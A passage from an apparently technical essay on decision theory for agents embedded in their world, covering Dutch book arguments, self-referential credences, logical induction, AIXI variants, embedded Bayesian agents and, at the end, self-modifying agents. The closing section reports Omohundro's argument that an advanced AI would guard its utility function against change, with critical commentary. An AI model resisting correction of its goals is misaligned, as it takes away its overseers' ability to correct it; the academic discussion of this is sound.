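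Demski turns to a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Its preferences apply to events, such as "it rains" or "the dealer erases my record", and an event never needs to specify everything. The main condition concerns two events E and F that can't both happen. The value of learning that one or the other happens must be their average, weighted by probability:

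V(E or F) = [P(E)V(E) + P(F)V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)]

If the trader values keeping her record at 8 and losing it at 0, and the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, she must value the whole situation at 6. Her own actions are events too, and so are facts about her memory, tastes and survival. She can therefore have coherent preferences about herself without first drawing a line between herself and the world.

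Jeffrey and Bolker's theory gives an embedded agent a way to express its preferences, which neither of the other replies does. It doesn't make the axioms any harder to satisfy, since a theorist can still include events fine-grained enough to make any behaviour consistent with them. It also doesn't fill the gaps in the trader's preferences, because Jeffrey and Bolker assume that the agent can compare any two events. The trader's inability to compare the egg and the album is as much of a problem for their theory as for von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

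When the agent is part of its environment, the money pump is therefore strongest as an argument against cyclic preferences. A trader with cyclic preferences among outcomes she really cares about will lose, as long as her preferences last and the dealer can keep making offers. The argument does not show that a trader with foresight and a secure memory must have complete preferences, and without completeness it does not lead to expected utility. How secure her memory must be depends on who can get access to it and how well it is protected, which the axioms do not cover.

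## A bettor whose beliefs decide the bet

A bettor has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. She treats her credences as fair prices, so she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1, and she would again have lost 20 cents.

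Her two purchases form a Dutch book. By a well-known theorem, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone if and only if her credences break the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no credence is below zero, that a certainty has credence 1, and that the credence that one of two incompatible things will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Credences are coherent if they satisfy these axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the argument from this theorem that a bettor ought to have coherent credences, because incoherent ones make it acceptable to take bets that lead to a sure loss. Bruno de Finetti, one of the argument's inventors, went further and identified degrees of belief with betting prices.

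The theorem assumes a fixed list of ways the world could be. Together, the two tickets lose money whether or not it rains, and the weather doesn't depend on what the bettor believes or bets. Buying the first ticket also doesn't change her mind about the second.

### A promotion that depends on doubt

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) describes a case in which the bettor's belief affects the outcome of the bet. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She can't hide how confident she is, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half.

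Suppose her credence is 0.6. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she is promoted, but with that credence she won't be, so she loses 60 cents. If her credence is 0.3, she will sell the same ticket for 30 cents. She will then be promoted, owe the buyer $1 and lose 70 cents. Her smallest possible loss is 50 cents, at a credence of exactly one half. The bookmaker needs no inside information, because he can tell from her price whether to buy or sell.

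The philosopher Michael Caie made this problem prominent in 2013 with a sentence that is true exactly when a certain agent's credence in it is below one half. The sentence resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), but Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, agrees with Caie that it is not a liar sentence, since it can be true without contradiction, for example when the agent's credence in it is 0.2.

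The contradiction appears when Alice knows her own credence. If it is 0.3, she can work out that she will be promoted, so coherence requires a credence of 1. If it is 0.6, she can work out that she won't be, so coherence requires 0. The same happens with every other number. Alice can have coherent credences about her promotion only if she is unsure what they are, and even then the bookmaker can take money from her at any price she names.

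Campbell-Moore reports that Caie responded by judging each set of credences only by what would happen if the agent had them, and recommending those that lose least. For Alice, these are a credence of 1/2 that she will be promoted and a credence of 1 that she won't. With these credences she is not promoted, so she loses 50 cents on the first ticket and nothing on the second, an average of 25 cents. The best coherent credences, 1/2 and 1/2, lose 50 cents on each ticket. Caie reached the same recommendation by asking which credences would be most accurate. The average squared distance from the truth is 0.125 for his pair and 0.25 for the coherent pair. He concluded that a rational agent must sometimes have incoherent credences.

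This solution works only if the bookmaker trades one ticket at a time. If he sells Alice both, she pays $1.50 and gets back $1, so she is certain to lose 50 cents, as in the rain bet. Campbell-Moore also showed that, for other sentences of this kind, Caie's standard can require negative credences or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. She showed too that its recommendations depend on how accuracy is measured, and she rejects the standard for these reasons.

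In her own view, Alice shouldn't bet at her credences. If she has a credence of 0 in her promotion and knows it, she knows that she will be promoted, and should pay anything up to a dollar for the ticket. The bookmaker can't profit from her at that price. But she can't then adopt the price as her credence, because she wouldn't be promoted if her credence were 1. No credence is stable, because whichever one she has gives her a reason to want another.

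Campbell-Moore's reply works because the boss responds to Alice's belief, not her bets. Campbell-Moore also considers a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's fair betting price for it is below one half, and leaves open what that price should be. Alice would face this problem if her boss responded to her betting prices instead of her belief, and separating prices from credences wouldn't help her. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that a rational agent should suspend judgment about such sentences. Suspending judgment protects Alice's money only if she may also refuse to name a price.

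A Dutch book counts against a set of credences because other credences would have avoided the loss. When every credence loses, the loss is no reason to prefer one to another. The original argument still applies to bets on rain and on any other event that doesn't depend on how likely the bettor thinks it is.

### A drug that makes people believe they can fly

Beliefs can also change between one bet and the next. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which requires a person's credence today to equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expects tomorrow's forecast to leave her credence in rain at either 0.8 or 0.4, and thinks these equally likely, her credence now should be 0.6. Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch strategy, a plan for offering bets at different times that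 guarantees a loss for anyone who violates it.

David Christensen objected to Reflection in 1991 with the example of a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Suppose the bettor has taken it and thinks it has an even chance of working. Her credence that she can fly is 0.01 today. Tomorrow it will be 0.91 if the drug works and still 0.01 if it doesn't. Reflection requires her credence today to be 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.46, which would mean she already thinks it almost as likely as not that she can fly.

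If she sensibly keeps her credence at 0.01, the bookmaker can proceed as follows:

1. Today he pays her 1 cent for a ticket worth $1 if she can fly, and they agree to cancel the sale if the drug doesn't work.
2. Today he also sells her, for 45 cents, a ticket worth 90 cents if the drug works.
3. Tomorrow, if the drug has worked, he sells the flying ticket back to her for 91 cents.

If the drug works, she receives 91 cents and pays out $1.36. If it doesn't, she loses only the 45 cents she paid for the second ticket. She loses 45 cents either way, even though she considers every trade fair when she makes it.

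The loss is certain, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with her beliefs today. Today's credences are coherent, and no set of bets placed today at today's prices would guarantee a loss. The bookmaker profits because her opinion when she sells the ticket differs from her opinion when she buys it back. Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker could profit from a married couple in the same way. If a wife will sell him a ticket for 1 cent and her husband will pay him 91 cents for it, the household loses 90 cents, but nobody concludes that either spouse must adopt the other's opinion.

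Following Reflection would also leave the bettor worse off when she bets with anyone else. With a credence of 0.46, she would pay any passer-by 46 cents today for a ticket that she has every reason to think worthless. She instead needs someone to keep her from betting until the drug wears off.

Several philosophers have tried to separate Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that don't. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. The two rain tickets meet this condition, since a ticket on any claim and a ticket on its denial would together lose 20 cents at the same prices. The flying bets don't meet it, because if "the drug works" meant "a coin lands heads", nothing would guarantee that the bettor bought back her ticket at 91 cents. Alice's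 loss doesn't meet it either, because it disappears if "Alice is promoted" is read as a claim about the weather.

A harder question is whether rejecting the Dutch strategy for Reflection also means rejecting a similar one for conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. This rule requires a person who learns E to adopt the credences she previously had on the supposition that E was true. Briggs argues in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that the strategy for conditionalization exposes incoherence, while the one for Reflection exposes self-doubt, which may be entirely reasonable. Mahtani's test does not settle the status of conditionalization.

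Van Fraassen's critics had mostly used cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to them and generalized the principle without relying on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, treats the original principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general. On this reading, it applies to the weather forecast and not to the drug. This seems the right restriction, but the betting argument doesn't determine which future changes count as learning, so the bettor has to decide for herself. A blow to the head, a persuasive friend or an engineer with access to her memory can all change what an embedded bettor believes.

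A selection process that rewarded money would remove bettors who took the drug and kept their wallets on them, whether or not their loss was irrational. It would favour those who avoided the drug or arranged protection, not those who prepared for the drug by raising their credence that they could fly.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The classical argument also requires something impossible of any agent smaller than its world. Its axioms require a bettor to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that a bettor doesn't can make a Dutch book against her. They instead require only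 that she avoid Dutch books that someone could find with limited computation.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell, while a slow deductive process proves one theorem after another. A trader is a rule that turns the prices so far into each day's orders. The rule for day n must be computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps can't exceed some fixed power of n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

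To value a trader's shares, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level under any such labelling, but has no upper limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits its prices.

Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing both a sentence and its negation at 60 cents, for one new sentence after another. A trader can sell a share in each, collect $1.20 and owe exactly $1. It gains 20 cents every time and risks very little, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making this mistake. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, generalizes the argument. If a polynomial-time method can detect a pattern in logic,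 a trader can use it to exploit prices that don't reflect the pattern, so the prices must come to reflect it. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

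The same approach gives an answer to Caie's problem. For each day, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 50 cents. If the price were repeatedly 40 cents, the sentences would be true, and a trader could gain 60 cents a share by buying them. If it were repeatedly 60 cents, they would be false, and a trader could gain 60 cents a share by selling them. Such trades drive the price towards 50 cents as the days pass. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner and asks her how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this claim will be below 80%." As the time approaches, her credence settles so close to 80% that she can't tell which side of it the scanner will report.

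The inductor avoids Alice's contradiction because it never knows its own prices exactly. Its margin of error keeps shrinking, but near 50 cents even a small error leaves it unsure whether the sentence is true. The continuity condition rules out the bookmaker who exploited Alice, because he switched abruptly from buying at any price below 50 cents to selling at any other price. A trader's orders must change continuously from buying to selling, so near 50 cents it can't place large orders on the correct side every time. Someone with a perfect scanner and no such restriction could still take about 50 cents a share from the inductor every day. The result therefore protects a bettor only against opponents who can't react to arbitrarily small differences in her prices.

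Logical inductors also satisfy a form of Reflection. They learn to trust their future prices more than their present ones, and the price they expect to set later approaches the price they set now. Christensen's drug is not a counterexample to these results, because an inductor's later prices come from the same algorithm run for longer, and the theory assumes that nothing in the world can interfere with that algorithm.

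These guarantees all concern the long run. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so a reasoner could price a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each for the first million days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its known rates of convergence are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task will need.

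### Choosing between options that describe the chooser

Logical induction covers beliefs, but a bettor also has to choose. Maximizing expected utility with an inductor's probabilities doesn't work in general, because the agent can't properly evaluate options it won't take, just as Demski and Garrabrant's robot couldn't evaluate the bill it wouldn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a theory of choice that doesn't require knowing what an untaken option would have yielded.

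In their central example, an agent has two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the agent always takes the better option, doesn't randomize and knows every logical fact, including what its program will do. If it takes the first option, the second is worth 1, and if it takes the second, that option is worth 0. Either way it takes the worse option, which contradicts the first assumption, so no such agent can exist.

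Oesterheld and colleagues consider instead an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
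- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. It gathers this evidence by following the hypothesis in some rounds and adding up the rewards received minus the rewards promised. As the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, this total must fall without limit.

In the central example, one hypothesis always recommends the first option and promises a reward of 1/2. The reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's total stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2 from some point on. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 1/2. The second option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the first in a share of rounds that approaches 100%, without ever needing to predict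 its own choice.

An auction among the hypotheses produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so a bad start doesn't exclude any hypothesis for good.

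Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if in each round the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees some minimum reward, and the size of that minimum, its average reward will in the long run be at least the average minimum. An agent that can refuse every bet without cost will therefore not keep losing to a bookmaker. The agent also learns to value an unpredictable option at its average payoff, whether a coin or a distant digit of π determines the result. The theorem covers environments that contain a description of the agent, including problems in which a predictor reads the agent's program before the agent chooses.

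This protection requires the agent to use slightly more computation than the hypotheses it judges. The theory also predicts little about what happens when the environment contains a second agent of the same kind, because the two can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone.

No single decision is guaranteed to be good. The agent may choose badly in its first million rounds, and it may go on making mistakes forever if they become rare enough. It also aims only at the reward in the current round, so it will accept an option that gives a high reward now and ruins every later choice. Coverage makes this more serious, because if a hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for jumping off a roof, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it tests it by jumping again and again. The proofs can require this because they assume that each decision leaves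 the agent undamaged and able to make another.

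## A universal learner that predicts its own actions

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent considers only the current reward. AIXI, the ideal learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, plans for all its future rewards with unlimited computation.

AIXI deals with its environment in turns. On each turn it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. An environment, in this theory, is a program that takes the history so far and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. AIXI starts with a list of all such programs. It gives environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each percept, AIXI multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that the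 environment gave to that percept, and rescales. It predicts the next percept with the weighted average

ξ(percept | history, action) = Σ w(ν | history) × ν(percept | history, action)

and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward under ξ.

If the true environment is on the list, these predictions soon become accurate. A generalization of a theorem by Ray Solomonoff shows that AIXI's total expected prediction error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ of the true environment's starting weight, however long the interaction lasts. For an environment with a 100-bit description, this limit is at most 100 bits.

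### What AIXI's optimality rules out

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates AIXI's by having at least as high an expected reward in every environment on the list and a higher one in some. AIXI's policy has the highest possible average expected reward over all these environments, weighted by their starting weights. Because every weight is above zero, a policy that dominated AIXI's would have a higher average, which is impossible.

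*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over AIXI's list of environments. For a rival policy to dominate a given one, the two must act differently after some history. But the list includes an environment that gives high reward forever if the agent takes the given policy's action at that point, and no reward if it takes the rival's, so the rival does worse there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the theorem for any list that contains all computable environments, and notes that the environment used in the proof has only finitely many states, so many shorter lists have the same problem. Even a policy of pressing one button forever is therefore Pareto optimal. AIXI differs from other policies only in having the highest average performance across the list under its own starting weights, which is a reason to prefer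 it only to the extent that those weights are justified.

Both theorems depend on a fixed interface, because they involve replacing one policy with another while the environment stays the same. A wholesaler who reads the shopkeeper's face is in effect a different environment for each policy she might have, so changing her policy while keeping the environment the same is no longer well defined.

AIXI's decisions are harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, it therefore can't consider the possibility that it is embedded in the environment or that the environment contains other AIXI agents.

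### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Joint AIXI models its actions and percepts as one alternating sequence, and each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole sequence. To predict the result of an action, it assumes that the action comes next in the sequence and computes which percept would follow. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting either the agent's actions or its percepts well.

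None of joint AIXI's hypotheses can reproduce the planning process that chooses its actions. The usual guarantee requires the true process to be among the hypotheses, so it doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and ask what joint AIXI can still learn in the worst case.

The test uses a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its percept is a reward equal to that choice. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that Solomonoff's method of prediction, which joint AIXI uses, can fail to learn this rule. In some infinite sequences, every second bit repeats the bit before it, but the probability the method gives the repeat falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If an adversary picks joint AIXI's actions from such a sequence, the probability that joint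 AIXI gives the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below the weight it initially gave the copying environment.

The trouble comes from programs that print a few symbols and then halt or loop forever, which make the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next add up to less than 1. Normalization, a standard correction, divides each of the two probabilities by their sum. Lattimore and his co-authors proved that the normalized method learns any computable rule that fixes the bits at recognizable positions, whatever the bits in between. Wyeth and Hutter deduced that normalized joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks its actions.

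So in the copying environment, joint AIXI without normalization eventually assigns the wrong percept a negligible probability compared with the right one. Its percept probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder belongs to programs that produce no further percept. In effect, the agent keeps assigning some probability to the world ending now.

The failure also requires the agent to treat its own actions as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant that uses the same programs but reweights them only by how well they predicted the percepts. They prove that the variant assigns any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI assigns it, so the variant learns the copying rule under any sequence of actions.

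Nobody knows whether normalization is enough for the ordinary predictor in environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a more powerful predictor, described below.

None of this shows that joint AIXI would fail if it chose its own actions. No computer could generate the sequences it fails to predict, and nobody has shown that its planning would ever produce one. In the copying environment, an agent that always chose 1 would collect every reward, and the resulting unbroken run of 1s would be as easy to predict as any sequence. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but planning also requires predicting what would follow the actions it doesn't take. Whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments remains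 unknown.

### A list that contains the agent

A learner has a grain of truth if it gives positive starting weight to the process that generates its experience. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem in 1962 showing that a Bayesian learner with a grain of truth almost surely comes to predict the whole future as well as someone who knows the true process. This holds even if the environment keeps changing, for instance because it contains other learners.

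Two AIXI agents that meet don't have a grain of truth, since neither one's policy is on the other's list. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing policies may only recreate the problem. If Ann adds Bob's policy to her list, her predictions and her best policy change. Bob must then add Ann's new policy to his list, which changes his best policy and makes Ann's list out of date again. They need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that same list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) poses the problem for any number of players, who may not know which game they are playing.

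In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a solution, which they called a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle.

A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random whenever the true probability is exactly the threshold p. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and neither answer is false. The logical inductor handled a similar sentence by staying uncertain whether the sentence's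 price was above or below 50 cents.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that such oracles exist. If a version of AIXI has a list made up of programs that can query one of these oracles, it can itself run as a program of that kind, so its list includes environments that contain it. Wyeth and Hutter regard this "reflective AIXI" as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. It has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's. It is also in one respect easier to compute than AIXI, because some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

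The repair has drawbacks. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation, so we can learn little from it about agents smaller than their world. When a program never produces an answer, the oracle can divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 arbitrarily. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, so in effect they have a consistent set of mutual predictions before they meet. Meulemans and colleagues constructed an alternative oracle that answers questions about the learner's own predictions and ignores programs that never answer, but the agents that use it must all start from the same weights and can't plan infinitely far ahead.

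### Self-AIXI and the assumption of independence

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It picks the action with the highest estimate, without planning its whole future. This choice is often a small improvement on its predicted behaviour. As it observes these improvements, it learns to predict more of them, so looking one step ahead should gradually amount to looking much further.

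Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls their assumptions unjustified and proves a weaker result without them, for a version that occasionally picks a random action and so ends up close to the best possible policy. Meulemans and colleagues showed that one of the original assumptions can fail. For some choices of the language Self-AIXI uses to measure description length, there is a computable environment in which it never comes to act as well as full planning would, even when judged by its own beliefs and even with a grain of truth. It can expect disaster from an action, never try it, and so never learn that this expectation was wrong.

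Random exploration corrects such false expectations of harm, but it can also wreck the agent. Meulemans and colleagues note that a proof of long-run optimality can still hold in that case, because every policy is equally good once the agent can no longer affect anything.

Self-AIXI also assumes that its policy and its environment are independent a priori, so the starting weight of a policy π together with an environment ν is the weight of π multiplied by the weight of ν. It therefore learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts.

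### Actions as evidence about similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their embedded Bayesian agents consider hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, as in joint AIXI. An embedded agent compares its actions by supposing in turn that it takes each one. After it acts, it updates the weights on its hypotheses using both its action and the percept that follows. If its list of hypotheses gives a grain of truth, its predictions become accurate, including those of its own behaviour.

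The theory also requires the agent to give every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise the agent couldn't evaluate an action it was certain not to take, which is the problem Demski and Garrabrant's robot had with the five-dollar bill.

Taking one's own action as evidence matters most when the environment contains similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so game theorists ordinarily recommend it. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent. If the agent takes its own choice as evidence, it expects the copy to choose the same, so it expects to get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

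In a repeated version, the agent initially assigns probability α to the other player being a copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes the other player's policy was drawn at random from the same pool as its own. It cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to fear retaliation. Cooperating instead of defecting gains it 1 if the other player is a copy and loses it 1 if not, so it cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

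The two players really are copies, so they always make the same choice. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would defect in each of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other player is a copy are α to (1 − α)mₖ. If α is 0.2, a copy becomes more likely than not when mₖ falls below 0.25. Suppose this first happens after three rounds, with m₃ = 0.2. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.16, and both cooperate from the fourth round on. If policies that would defect forever make up a quarter or more of the pool, a copy never becomes more likely than not, and both players defect forever.

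So the outcome depends on α, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large. Two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as two different agents of similar complexity, so a learner that favours short descriptions should expect to meet copies and near-copies of itself. They prove more generally that, under any measure of description length, Solomonoff's weights never make policy and environment independent, and that some policy-environment pairs are linked arbitrarily strongly.

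Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and its environment consists almost entirely of a copy of it. Describing the two together takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing them separately takes about 2,000. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error is therefore about twice as high if it assumes that it and its environment are independent. Because this is only an upper limit, an agent that allows for the link between them may still predict worse in a particular universe than one that assumes independence. Averaged over all universes according to its starting weights, though, it never predicts worse.

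These agents need a different notion of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion, no player could do better by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that ordinary Bayesian players with a grain of truth come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Embedded Bayesian players instead approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Two copies that cooperate are in such an equilibrium if each believes that, if it defected, the other would too. Neither ever defects, so nothing contradicts the belief. If all the players also agree about what would happen if one of them changed policy, they are in an embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation between copies can be an embedded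 equilibrium, but it is never a Nash equilibrium in this game.

Whether cooperating is rational is still disputed. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning treats an action as an intervention from outside the world, which is artificial when the agent's deliberation is part of that world, though right for an agent that stands outside it. But they also chose evidential reasoning because it makes cooperation possible, so their result isn't independent support for evidential reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter's copying environment shows that treating actions as evidence can also damage a learner's predictions.

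An ordinary Bayesian agent can also cooperate. If its list of possible environments includes one that copies its action, and it gives this environment enough weight, it will cooperate because it believes its choice causes the other player's. The belief is false, but the agent never sees anything that refutes it. Embedding adds a true and simple explanation for the same behaviour.

Outside repeated games with known rewards, the equilibrium concept rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent need only believe that any departure from its policy would bring disaster. Such traps can be worse for an agent that treats its own actions as evidence, because it may take the departure itself as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. *Bad Universal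 Priors* proved a similar result for Pareto optimality, showing that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

### Bits on the world's tape

Embedded Bayesian agents keep part of AIXI's interface. Every universe they consider produces actions and percepts in strict alternation. The agent's decision always becomes its next action, and nothing in the world damages the machinery that makes the decision. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how such an agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals.

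Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 with a series of models called space-time embedded intelligence. In the most extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it makes a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's theorems need a policy that one can vary while the rest of the world stays fixed, and there is no such policy when the world may overwrite the agent's bits at any moment.

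Hutter's optimality theorem therefore guarantees very little for an embedded agent. It rules out no policy even with a fixed interface, and without one its comparison between policies has no clear meaning. Embedding weakens the guarantee about learning less, since an agent whose hypotheses include itself can learn to predict what it and others will do if it has a suitable oracle and survives long enough.

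## An agent that can rewrite itself

AIXI and its variants never change how they make decisions, but a program with access to its own source code can. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that this ability would make almost any sufficiently advanced system coherent. In his account, a system that finds exploitable preferences in itself will remove them, because they waste resources it could use for its goals. Once its preferences fit a utility function, it will protect that function from changes, because a future self with different goals would pursue those goals instead.

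Self-repair would fill a gap in the argument from selection, because evolution and markets act only on weaknesses that a rival is currently exploiting. As Omohundro explained in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a self-improving system would search its own structure for every possible weakness and remove those it had the resources to remove. It could therefore correct preferences that left it open to a money pump before anyone exploited them, as long as it could foresee the exploitation.

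Both parts treat the agent as one of the things it chooses between, but the theorems behind them don't. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes an agent that already has a ranking of lotteries, and doesn't cover which ranking to adopt. *AI prediction case study 5* critiques Omohundro's paper and identifies a key assumption in it, that AI systems will want to re-express their goals as a utility function. It adds that some people don't want to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, which should count as evidence against him.

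An agent may also have no best way to repair its preferences. Suppose that a trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A decides to give up one of these preferences. If she gives up her preference for C over A, she will rank A first and end up with A. The other two repairs would lead her to B and to C. By her present preferences, the repair that leads to A is better than the one that leads to B, which is better than the one that leads to C, but that one is better than the repair that leads to A. The repairs therefore form the same cycle, and someone could charge her each time she switched from one planned repair to another. Any of the three would stop her losses, so she has a reason to make one, but her preferences don't determine which utility function she should end up with.

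### A clock-repairing robot and its new goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats protection more exactly. It starts from the usual model, in which an agent exchanges actions and percepts with its environment, and splits each action into what the agent does in the world and its choice of policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any change at any time and knows what each change would do. It adds up the utility from each step, which lies between 0 and 1, discounting each later step by a further factor γ below 1.

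Such an agent can value its future in three ways:

- **Hedonistic.** It scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- **Ignorant.** It scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever changes it makes.
- **Realistic.** It scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts what its changed self would really do.

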